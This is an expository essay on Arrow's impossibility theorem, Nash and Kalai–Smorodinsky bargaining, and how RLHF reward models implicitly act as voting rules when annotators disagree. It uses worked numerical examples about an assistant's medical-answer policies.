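# Bargaining solutions and personalized models as ways around Arrow's impossibility theorem

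## Arrow's theorem and the ranking it asks for

Arrow's impossibility theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. Roughly, Arrow proved that no method can combine every possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking while meeting a short list of mild-looking conditions. The theorem is relevant to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people want, because developers usually train one model on the judgments of many people who disagree. Two proposals are meant to get around it. In one, people bargain over the model's behavior, starting from what each of them would get if the talks failed. In the other, each person gets their own model, so they don't have to agree. Whether either proposal works depends on exactly what Arrow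 ruled out, which is less than the theorem's reputation suggests.

### A cycle among three users

Suppose one AI model serves three users who often ask it about medicines, and its developer can choose from three response policies. Under policy A the model answers in full. Under B it answers and attaches warnings. Under C it declines and refers the user to a doctor. User 1 wants information and ranks the policies ABC, from best to worst. User 2 is cautious and likes the warnings, so their ranking is BCA. User 3 would rather the model didn't answer medical questions, but prefers a plain answer to one with warnings, so their ranking is CAB.

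Letting the majority decide between each pair of policies produces a cycle. Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever policy the developer picks, two of the three users prefer the same alternative. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the order of the rounds determines the result. If the first vote is between A and B and the winner then faces C, C wins. If the first vote is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between C and A, B wins.

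The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces the subject with the same three rankings. Each user has a coherent ranking with a clear favorite, but the group has neither. For a long time, writers on voting responded by examining other methods one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down properties that any decent method should have and asked which methods have them.

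### Arrow's conditions

An option is anything the group might choose, here a response policy. A profile lists each person's preferences over the options, such as "ABC, BCA, CAB" for three people. A social welfare ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of the options for the whole group, derived from its members' preferences. Complete means that for any two options, one is ranked above the other or they are tied. Transitive means that whenever the group ranks X no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, it also ranks X no lower than Z.

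Arrow allowed a rule to use only ordinal information, the order in which each person ranks the options. Ordinal utilities are numbers that record only this order, so someone who assigns 10, 9 and 0 to A, B and C has the same ordinal preferences as someone who assigns 10, 1 and 0. Cardinal utility is a numerical measure of preference that is fixed except for each person's choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. If the numbers are cardinal utilities, moving from C to B is worth nine times as much to the first person as moving from B to A. Saying that one person's move is worth more than another's also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that sets one person's welfare, or gain in welfare, against another's. Arrow thought such comparisons meaningless, so he saw no use for information about how strong anyone's preferences are.

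His conditions, in the form on which later writers settled, are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the rule always produces a social welfare ordering, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others want.
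- Pairwise independence: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people regard X and Y.

Majority voting on pairs meets all of these conditions except social ordering. Unrestricted domain is included because a designer has to choose a rule before learning what people want. It can seem excessive, since three options allow 13 rankings with ties, which gives 2,197 possible profiles for three people, many of them odd. If the designer does know something about people's preferences in advance, the problem may disappear. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles among an odd number of people if the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's ideal. The three medical policies lie along a line from frank to cautious, but User 3 doesn't meet Black's condition because they prefer both ends to the middle.

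Pairwise independence is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but bargaining theory has a different condition with the same name. The Borda count, which gives options points for their position in each voter's ranking, violates pairwise independence. With four options, it gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. If one voter ranks the options ABCD and two rank them BACD, B scores 11 and A scores 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 and A takes the lead, although no voter has changed whether they prefer A or B. The change may carry real information, since someone who puts B last perhaps dislikes it more than someone who puts it second, but the voter may also be lying to help A.

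By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options. Arrow worked out his original version for two people and three options in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). In place of weak Pareto, that version required that an option never drop in the group ranking because somebody has come to like it more, and that no group preference hold regardless of what people want.

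One step shows how the argument works. Suppose there are two users, and the group once ranks A above B although only user 1 prefers A. By pairwise independence, the group must rank A above B whenever the two users split this way. Now let user 1 rank the options ABC and user 2 rank them BCA. The group ranks A above B, as just shown, and B above C, because both users do. By transitivity it must also rank A above C, although user 2 prefers C. By pairwise independence, user 1 now prevails whenever the users split this way over A and C too. Repeating the step with other profiles extends this to every pair, which makes user 1 a dictator. Treating every disagreement as a tie doesn't avoid the problem, because the ties also lead to violations of transitivity.

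The link to the three users' circle is exact. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved directly that any rule meeting the other four conditions produces a cycle for some profile, and that for some profile the cycle runs through all the options, leaving no ranking at all. Many groups agree enough for majority voting to rank their options, but no rule meeting those four conditions can guarantee a ranking for every group.

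### One reward model for many people

Developers of language models rarely hold votes, but a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also combines people's preferences. Human annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer pools these choices and fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score. Developers usually assume, following the Bradley–Terry model, that an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))), so a larger gap in score makes the higher-scoring response more likely to be picked. The developer then trains the language model towards responses with high scores. Because the formula uses the same r for everybody, the fitting procedure treats disagreement as noise around a common opinion, even when annotators want different things, and the scores are some compromise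 among their preferences.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the compromise in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and no constraints on each response's score. The fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, which measures how often a response wins against a randomly drawn rival. If the developer first replaces each set of labels with the majority's verdict, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority. A developer who chooses a loss function for statistical convenience therefore also chooses a voting rule. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) find the same thing in learned auctions and ranking systems, where training settles conflicts between people "whether or not designers acknowledge" it.

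For the three users, the idealized reward model turns the cycle into a tie, giving A, B and C equal scores because each policy wins half of its comparisons. Suppose the pool of sampled responses now contains two wordings of B, between which nobody has a preference. A then wins 5/9 of its comparisons, each version of B wins 1/2, and C wins only 4/9, because A's advantage over B and C's disadvantage against B are each counted twice. The reward model ranks A first and C last, although no user's preferences have changed. This is the Borda count's violation of pairwise independence again, and language models are unusually exposed to it because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, sampled responses cluster around a few answers, with many paraphrases of each.

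Even respectable voting rules can produce different rankings from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which each of three options comes first under one rule: the Borda count yields CBA, instant runoff (repeatedly removing the option with the fewest first places) yields ABC, and ranked pairs yields BCA.

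Real reward models can do worse than the ideal because they have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so all their scores depend on shared parameters. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses that differ only in one feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A reward proportional to that feature can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, so it can never put the middle one first, even if every annotator likes it best. The paper builds on an earlier proof that fitting a linear reward by standard methods can reverse a unanimous preference. This violates weak Pareto, which every ordinary voting method satisfies.

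Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that under a standard model in which three or more annotators rank responses independently at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Real people's preferences have more in common than this model assumes. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, cycles were no more common on any of nine criteria than random rankings would produce (about 21%), and they were rarer on some. This suggests a weak shared taste with individual variation around it. Thousands of possible responses will therefore include a cycle somewhere, but a given handful may well have none.

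Training also no longer relies on pooled comparisons alone. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with values described in a written constitution. This moves the aggregation earlier, to when somebody decides what goes into the document and whose views count.

### Where the fit with Arrow's setting is loose

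*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies Arrow's theorem directly to reward models. It argues that every way of fitting a reward model to several annotators gives up one of the classical conditions, and that developers usually leave the choice implicit. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first needs some care because training differs from Arrow's setting in both its inputs and its outputs.

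In Arrow's theorem, each voter ranks every option on a fixed list. Annotators compare only a few pairs, and the reward model extends their judgments to new responses, new prompts and a wider public. It also isn't obvious what the options are. Conitzer and colleagues consider single responses, probability distributions over responses, and complete settings of a model's parameters. The reward model produces scores, which by construction give a transitive ranking, but the gaps between scores also matter because they determine how far later training shifts the language model towards one response and away from another.

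The finished model assigns a probability to each possible response instead of ranking the responses for its users. It can therefore choose at random, which Arrow's framework doesn't allow for. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, a random choice among responses that no other random choice beats by majority on average. For the three users, it gives each policy a probability of one third, without requiring a group preference between A and B. The users may not want a medical assistant that decides at random how frank to be.

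So the theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to RLHF. The underlying conflict remains, because three people each want something different from one model, and some procedure decides what they get.

### Three ways out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a remark that Arrow's theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information. The remark suggests two remedies, which are to use more information or to try to do less. With AI, a third possibility is to divide up the thing being decided, which an electorate choosing one president can't do.

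Grades could provide more information than rankings. Suppose the three users call each policy good, acceptable or terrible, and the developer ranks policies by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions when the conditions refer to grades instead of rankings. But it depends on "good" meaning roughly the same thing to everyone. If people's thresholds can differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies. Cardinal utilities are another source of information, but Amartya Sen proved that they don't help without some interpersonal comparison. Bargaining theory uses cardinal utilities and adds a disagreement point, which consists of the utilities the parties receive if they reach no agreement.

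Asking for a choice instead of a full ranking does not by itself avoid the impossibility, even though a developer needs only one policy to deploy and has no obvious need to know which of the two rejected policies the group prefers. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives a version in which the impossibility comes from requiring choices from different sets of options to be consistent, as they would be if they followed a single ranking, and warns that merely weakening this requirement "offers little relief". Someone who takes this route has to accept that the group's choice between A and B may change when C becomes available or drops out, or give up some other condition.

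If each user can have a different policy, the developer chooses among 27 assignments of policies to users instead of among three policies. One assignment gives user 1 policy A, user 2 policy B and user 3 policy C. If the users care only about their own models, nobody prefers any other assignment to that one, so the conflict disappears. Self-interest alone would not remove it, because Arrow's own proof covers people who care only about their own consumption, as long as there is more than one commodity to share out. A ranking of all 27 assignments would still contain the old cycle, among the three assignments that give everyone the same policy. The developer can ignore that cycle because giving user 1 policy A doesn't stop user 2 from having policy B. This holds only while the users are indifferent to one another's models. Sen showed that when people do care about one another's choices, letting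 them decide their own private matters can conflict even with weak Pareto.

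## Nash bargaining and the condition it gives up

The disagreement point gives bargaining theory information that no ranking of the policies contains. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proved that, given this point, a few conditions on a fair bargain leave only one possible outcome. He had in mind an employer facing a labor union, or two states negotiating over trade, and he didn't discuss voting. But his rule also ranks outcomes for a group. It gives up pairwise independence, which lets it produce a ranking where majority voting produces a cycle.

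### Utilities and a fallback

A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes, each written as a list of the parties' utilities, and a disagreement point d, the utilities they get without an agreement. Nash obtained cardinal utilities from choices between gambles, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, their utility for B is halfway between their utilities for A and C. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so if u describes a person's preferences, au + b does too for any positive a.

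Suppose users 1 and 2 from the medical example have to agree on one policy. Both prefer B (answer with warnings) to C (decline), so they rule out C. User 1 assigns 9 to A (answer in full) and 4 to B. User 2 assigns 2 to A and 4 to B. If they can't agree, the developer withdraws the assistant and each of them gets 0. Writing user 1's value first, A is (9, 2), B is (4, 4) and the disagreement point d is (0, 0).

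The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For two people this Nash product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), and a larger group has one factor per person. The Nash product is 18 for A and 16 for B. But the parties can also agree on a lottery, which Nash counted as a feasible outcome. Choosing A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise gives expected utilities of 7 and 2.8, whose product is 19.6. No other lottery gives a higher product, so this one is the Nash solution.

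In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 instead of 17) but a lower product (56). Maximizing the sum would therefore leave the ball with Bill, but that result depends on arbitrary units. If all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by three, the sum would be higher with the ball going to Jack. The products would become 180 and 168, so the Nash solution would still be the original trade.

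### Four conditions and one solution

Textbooks usually derive the Nash solution from four conditions:

- Efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for both parties than the solution.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties' utilities leaves the bargaining problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of someone's utility doesn't change which agreement the parties reach.
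- Contraction consistency: an outcome chosen from a larger set is still chosen from a smaller set that contains it, with the same disagreement point.

Nash numbered only three conditions. He built scale invariance into his definition of utility and, for simplicity, set everyone's utility at the disagreement point to zero. He also assumed that at least one feasible outcome benefits both parties, and that the feasible set is bounded, includes its boundary, and contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee the last property.

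The two users' problem illustrates his proof. The units are arbitrary, so we can divide user 1's utilities by 7 and user 2's by 2.8, which moves the outcome with the highest product from (7, 2.8) to (1, 1). A becomes (9/7, 5/7) and B becomes (4/7, 10/7), so the utilities add up to 2 at A, at B and at every lottery between them. No feasible point has a higher sum. The same is true of any problem rescaled so that the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). If some feasible point had a sum above 2, the line from (1, 1) to that point would pass through outcomes with a product above 1, which contradicts (1, 1) having the highest product.

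The feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two users and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. If every point of the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal gains, and efficiency would then leave only (1, 1). The feasible set is smaller than the square but still contains (1, 1), so by contraction consistency (1, 1) is the solution there too. Converting back to the original units gives (7, 2.8).

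This argument depends most on contraction consistency, which has also attracted most of the criticism. Nash's defense was that two people who would settle on some outcome when many deals are open should also be willing to agree in advance not to pursue certain other deals. But suppose the developer rules out every lottery that gives A a probability above 0.6. User 1's best possible result falls from 9 to 7, while user 2's remains 4. The Nash solution doesn't move, although it is now the best that user 1 can get. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) cites the economist William Thomson, who asked why a compromise shouldn't shift against someone when all the lost options favored that person. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does shift, and it also avoids a related defect of Nash's rule, which can leave a party worse off when the set of possible deals grows.

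### The two independence conditions

Contraction consistency is easy to confuse with Arrow's pairwise independence because both are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Contraction consistency requires the group's choice to stay the same when some of the options it didn't choose are removed and everyone's utilities are unchanged. Under pairwise independence, the options stay fixed, and the group must still rank A and B the same way if people change only their opinions of C.

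Arrow may have contributed to the confusion. He motivated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the story is naturally read as one candidate becoming unavailable while everyone's preferences stay the same. It therefore illustrates something like Nash's condition better than Arrow's own, although scholars still disagree about whether Arrow made a mistake.

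Contraction consistency also pushes a group towards having a ranking, which is a problem for anyone who hopes bargaining will avoid one. In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, Peters and Wakker (1991) studied rules that pick exactly one outcome from every bargaining set. They proved that such a rule meets contraction consistency if and only if it always picks the best outcome according to some fixed set of pairwise comparisons. In these comparisons, x is better than y if the rule picks x from a set that contains y. The rule can't also pick y from another set that contains x, because it would then have to pick both x and y from the overlap of the two sets.

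These comparisons can still form a cycle. In one of Peters and Wakker's examples, an efficient rule for three people picks (2, 1, 1) over (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) over (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) over (2, 1, 1). This is the same kind of cycle as Condorcet's, even though the rule meets Nash's most controversial condition. With two people, a cycle needs at least four outcomes, and a mild continuity condition rules cycles out. With three or more people, continuity isn't enough to rule them out for rules that pick a single outcome.

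The Nash solution does not produce this cycle. With d at zero, the parties' utilities have a product of 2 in all three outcomes, so the outcomes tie. Nakada and Nakamura give a more general result for solutions that may select several tied outcomes. They hold the disagreement point at zero and drop the assumption that the parties can use lotteries. An efficient and continuous solution then meets a version of contraction consistency that allows for ties if and only if it selects the highest-ranked outcomes in a complete and transitive ranking.

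### Why cardinal utilities don't help by themselves

The Nash solution uses cardinal utilities, but Sen's 1970 result shows that these alone do not explain how it escapes Arrow's theorem. Applied to utilities, pairwise independence means that if everyone's utilities for x and y are the same in two profiles, the group ranks x and y the same way in both. This condition is weaker than Arrow's, since it lets the group ranking change when people's utilities change but their order doesn't. By Sen's theorem, as presented in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022), no rule for ranking three or more options can combine this condition with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship if the group ranking must stay the same when the zero and unit of any one person's utility scale change.

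The reason is that two utilities contain no information beyond their order once the zero and the unit are free. User 1 gives A and B the utilities 9 and 4. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 5 turns these into 1 and 0. Someone who was horrified by warnings might have assigned 1,000 and 4, but subtracting 4 and dividing by 996 turns these into 1 and 0 too. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the general formula. Multiplying by a = (p′ − q′)/(p − q) and adding b = q′ − aq turns the utilities p and q into any other pair p′ and q′ in the same order. Each person's utilities can be rescaled separately. So if people order A and B the same way in two profiles, a change of zeros and units makes their utilities for A and B identical in both, and the group must rank A and B the same way in both. A rule that takes one pair at a time can therefore use only the order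 of each person's preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains the result by counting the options in a comparison. If someone says that moving from C to B is worth nine times as much as moving from B to A, the comparison involves three policies, so pairwise independence prevents the group from using it to rank any two of them.

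Sen concluded that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons, and Blackorby and Bossert agree. But a rule can also avoid the impossibility by using information about more than two options at a time. Baccelli's main example is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. The result does not depend on each person's original zero and unit, and the rule meets all the conditions of Sen's theorem except pairwise independence. Nash bargaining is similar, but it needs only one point besides the two options being compared.

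### How the fallback can reverse a ranking

Once the disagreement point is in view, a person's preferences about x and y contain more than an order. The ratio

(u(x) − u(d)) / (u(y) − u(d))

compares what the person gains from x with what they gain from y. Replacing u by au + b doesn't affect it, because b cancels within each difference and a then cancels between numerator and denominator. For user 1, with A as x and B as y, the ratio is 9/4. For user 2 it is 2/4. Multiplied together they give 1.125, and since this is more than 1, A has the higher Nash product. The rule needs no other information about the two policies.

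Now suppose user 2's doctor has given them a leaflet about their medicines. It would be somewhat useful if the developer withdrew the assistant, so user 2's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 1. The leaflet doesn't change how much user 2 values A or B.

| | Utilities | Product with d = (0, 0) | Product with d = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = A, answer in full | (9, 2) | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
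| y = B, answer with warnings | (4, 4) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Ranked higher | | A | B |

The ranking of A and B has reversed, although nobody's utility for A or B has changed. This violates pairwise independence, even in the weaker form that applies to utilities. If lotteries are available, the probability of A in the Nash solution drops from 0.6 to 0.35. Contraction consistency still holds, because it only covers cases where the disagreement point stays the same.

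The leaflet matters because it reduces both of user 2's gains by the same amount, which is a larger share of the smaller gain. A used to give user 2 half as much benefit as B, and now gives a third as much. In a negotiation, user 2 would have less reason to accept A rather than walk away.

### From a bargain to a social ranking

Nash asked which outcome two people would choose from a given set. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), instead asked, as Arrow had, how a society should rank its options for any preferences its members might have. They added an option called the origin, which everyone considers worse than all the others, such as a disaster that strikes the whole society. People report their preferences over lotteries among all the options, including the origin. These preferences determine cardinal utilities, as they do for Nash, and the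 origin takes the place of d.

Kaneko and Nakamura imposed four conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- Independence with neutrality: society's ranking of x and y depends only on people's preferences over lotteries among x, y and the origin, and the names of the options don't matter.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's preferences among them doesn't change society's ranking.
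- Continuity: a strict social preference doesn't disappear after an arbitrarily small change in people's utilities.

Arrow's independence condition lets society's ranking of two options depend only on people's preferences about those two options. Kaneko and Nakamura's version also lets it depend on people's preferences about the origin. This addition is enough to avoid the impossibility, and exactly one rule meets their four conditions. It ranks options by the product of everyone's gains over the origin.

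A short version of the proof starts from the fact that a person's preferences among lotteries over x, y and the origin reveal only the ratio of their gain from x to their gain from y. Society's ranking of x and y therefore depends only on these ratios, so multiplying one person's gains from both options by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

Take two people and two options with equal products, such as gains of (6, 2) and (3, 4). Dividing the first person's gains by 3 and the second person's by 2 turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose society preferred (2, 1) to (1, 2). If the two people exchanged preferences, the options would swap gains, so society would have to reverse its ranking. But under anonymity, the exchange cannot change the ranking. Society must therefore be indifferent, and the same reasoning applies to any two options with equal products.

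In a larger group, we can get from any list of gains to any other with the same product by changing two people's gains at a time and keeping the product of those two constant. Society is indifferent between the lists before and after each step, so by transitivity it is indifferent between the first list and the last. If x has a higher product than y, we can raise everyone's gain from y by the same percentage until the products are equal. Everyone prefers the improved y to the original, so society does too. Society is indifferent between x and the improved y, so it must prefer x to the original y.

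This version of the argument requires anonymity but not continuity. If some people may count for more than others, the solution can maximize a product in which each person's gain has its own exponent, or weight. In the two users' case with d = (0, 0), A beats B if user 1 has more than about 46% of the total weight. A group that can't agree on the weights could use one of the "coarse" solutions that Nakada and Nakamura propose, in which one outcome beats another only if it ranks higher under every weighting in a set. If the set covered all weights for user 1 between 40% and 60%, the rule would leave A and B unranked and allow either.

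### What happens to Arrow's conditions

Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem implies that Nash bargaining with a fixed disagreement point is itself a social welfare ordering, and their proof relies on transitivity. So bargaining still produces a group ranking, and it avoids Arrow's theorem by basing that ranking on information that Arrow excluded.

To see the difference, suppose the three users from the original cycle assign the policies the utilities below, and each has a disagreement utility of 0.

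| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer in full | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B, answer with warnings | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| C, decline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The individual rankings are still ABC, BCA and CAB, so majority voting still cycles. The Nash product puts B first and ties A with C. Users 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, but B ranks higher because user 2 would lose two-thirds of their gain in a move from B to A. If user 3's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 0.5, the products become 4.5 for A, 3.75 for B and 5 for C. B drops from first place to last, although again no user has changed their view of any policy.

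The ranking covers only outcomes that leave everyone better off than d. Suppose the two users in the earlier example had good enough alternatives to put d at (5, 5). Policy B, worth 4 to each of them, would leave both worse off than no agreement, but two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so B would score 1 while A scored −12. Kaneko and Nakamura avoid this problem by assuming that the origin is worse than everything else. This narrows Arrow's unrestricted domain a little, since nobody may rank the origin above an option. Baccelli calls a similar restriction to positive utilities "rather innocuous". In actual bargaining, though, this restriction can matter a great deal, because anyone with a good enough fallback can veto an option that everyone else wants.

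Which other condition the Nash product gives up depends partly on how d is treated. If d is one more option and each person's zero can be chosen freely, pairwise independence fails, as the leaflet example showed. Alternatively, each person's zero can be fixed at d, so that only the unit can be chosen freely. Baccelli points out that some rules then satisfy weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and pairwise independence for utilities, as long as all utilities are positive. Under further technical conditions, all such rules raise each person's utility to a positive power and multiply the results. With zeros fixed at d, the Nash product keeps the weaker form of independence and gives up Arrow's restriction on what people may report.

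Arrow's own version of pairwise independence refers to rankings, and the Nash product violates it on either accounting. If d stays at (0, 0) and user 2's utility for A drops from 2 to 1, both users still order A and B as before, but A's product falls to 9 and B wins. The choice of accounting matters little in practice, because someone still has to decide where each person's zero lies. This leaves open whether multiplying gains measured from those zeros amounts to comparing one person's welfare with another's.

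### Is the disagreement point irrelevant?

A critic might object that the content of the assistant's answers shouldn't depend on a leaflet that user 2 will never need. The users are choosing between A and B, both prefer either policy to losing the assistant, and the developer has no wish to withdraw it. Arrow defended pairwise independence along these lines in 1963, arguing that society could ideally observe people's preferences among feasible options but could never observe their preferences among infeasible ones.

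This objection is weak where the disagreement point is a real possibility, as in a negotiation where either party can bring it about by refusing to sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar point about the 2000 US presidential election. Whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush shouldn't depend on what people thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was running, so voters' opinions of him were relevant in the ordinary sense and as easy to observe as any others. Pairwise independence excludes opinions of Nader as well as opinions of Lincoln. Preferences about a fallback that either side can trigger are relevant and observable in the same way as opinions of Nader.

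Kaneko and Nakamura's origin is more like Lincoln. Nobody would choose a disaster for the whole society, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether a user places an answer with warnings three or four times as far above catastrophe as a refusal. The ratio would also depend on which catastrophe the user had in mind. Defenders of the origin have to say that it is a useful measuring point even though it isn't a realistic option, and that some measuring points are better than others.

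They have a case, because judgments about fairness often depend on third options. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. To know whether either envies the other, we have to ask whether they would prefer to swap baskets, and the swap is a third option. A rule that gives weight to envy when comparing this division with another therefore violates pairwise independence.

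An example about wealth, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what a common zero can add. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor. Paul favors moving a little of Peter's wealth to him, and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Peter were the poor one and Paul the rich one, so a rule that considers only who prefers what has to treat the two transfers alike. The Nash product can distinguish them if both people's gains are measured from a common zero of destitution. If taking from rich Peter changes the gains from (100, 1) to (99, 2), the product rises from 100 to 198. If taking from poor Peter changes them from (2, 99) to (1, 100), it falls from 198 to 100. The product rises in the first case because Peter loses only 1% of what he has while Paul doubles what he has.

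This doesn't justify every disagreement point. User 2's leaflet moved the decision towards user 2's favorite policy because user 2 had less to lose. That is plausible as a prediction about negotiations but harder to accept as a principle of fairness, since wealth would strengthen someone's position in the same way, and so would a threat that made the other side's fallback worse. Nash kept threats out of his 1950 model by assuming that neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent.

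The use of d also gives people a reason to lie. User 2 could get policy B by convincing the developer that a leaflet exists, even if it doesn't. The Borda count can be abused in the same way, and the political scientist Iain McLean defended pairwise independence by arguing that voting rules without it are highly vulnerable to manipulation. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. A developer with millions of users knows much less. It would have to decide what "without an agreement" means for an AI system, then estimate how each user would fare in that case.

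## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: a choice without a ranking

The Nash solution ignores the most each party could have hoped to get. When the developer in the medical example ruled out every lottery worth more than 7 to user 1, the two users still settled on 7 for user 1. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a solution that does respond to such changes. Also unlike the Nash solution, it makes choices that no fixed ranking of outcomes can explain, which matters for Arrow's theorem.

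### Equal fractions of the best case

The ideal point lists the highest utility each party could get from any agreement that leaves no one below the disagreement point. Usually no single agreement gives everyone their ideal utility. Suppose users 1 and 2 are choosing between policy A, worth (9, 2), and policy B, worth (4, 4), with the disagreement point d at (0, 0). Their ideal point is (9, 4), since user 1 could get 9 from A and user 2 could get 4 from B.

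The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. If a is the ideal point, the solution for two parties satisfies

(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to a on a graph. For the two users, it is a lottery that chooses A with probability 10/19, or about 53%, and B otherwise. Their expected utilities are about 6.63 and 2.95, or 74% of each user's ideal. The Nash solution chooses A with probability 60%, which leaves user 1 with 78% of their ideal and user 2 with 70%.

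Howard Raiffa suggested the formula in 1953 as something an impartial arbitrator could use, and Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the conditions that single it out in their 1975 paper. Like the Nash solution, it doesn't depend on the zero or unit anyone chooses for their utilities. If user 1 doubles all their utilities, their gain and their largest possible gain both double, so the fraction stays the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* mistakenly lists the solution as failing this test.

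In practice the two solutions are often close. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The EU's utility is 1 − t. The candidate wants a high tariff but dislikes risk, so its utility is √t. The Nash solution sets the tariff at 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at 0.38. Both would set it at 0.5 if the candidate's utility were t, so a bargainer who dislikes risk does worse under either solution.

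### When more options leave someone worse off

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that under the Nash solution, better opportunities can hurt a party. Suppose two parties can agree on (0, 1), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4) or any lottery among these and the disagreement point (0, 0). If (1, 0.7) then replaces (3/4, 3/4), the parties' options are no worse, because a lottery between (0, 1) and (1, 0.7) can give both parties more than 3/4.

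| Listed outcomes | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.70) | (0.77, 0.77) |

Whatever party 1 receives, party 2's maximum payoff is at least as high in the larger set. For example, if party 1 gets 0.75, party 2's maximum rises from 0.75 to 0.775. Yet the Nash solution cuts party 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both parties' payoffs to 10/13, about 0.77.

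Individual monotonicity rules out such cuts. It requires that if the feasible set grows and the other party's ideal utility stays the same, a party must not end up with less. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that for two parties, exactly one rule satisfies this condition together with symmetry, scale invariance and efficiency, here in the strong sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Of Nash's conditions, this list drops only contraction consistency.

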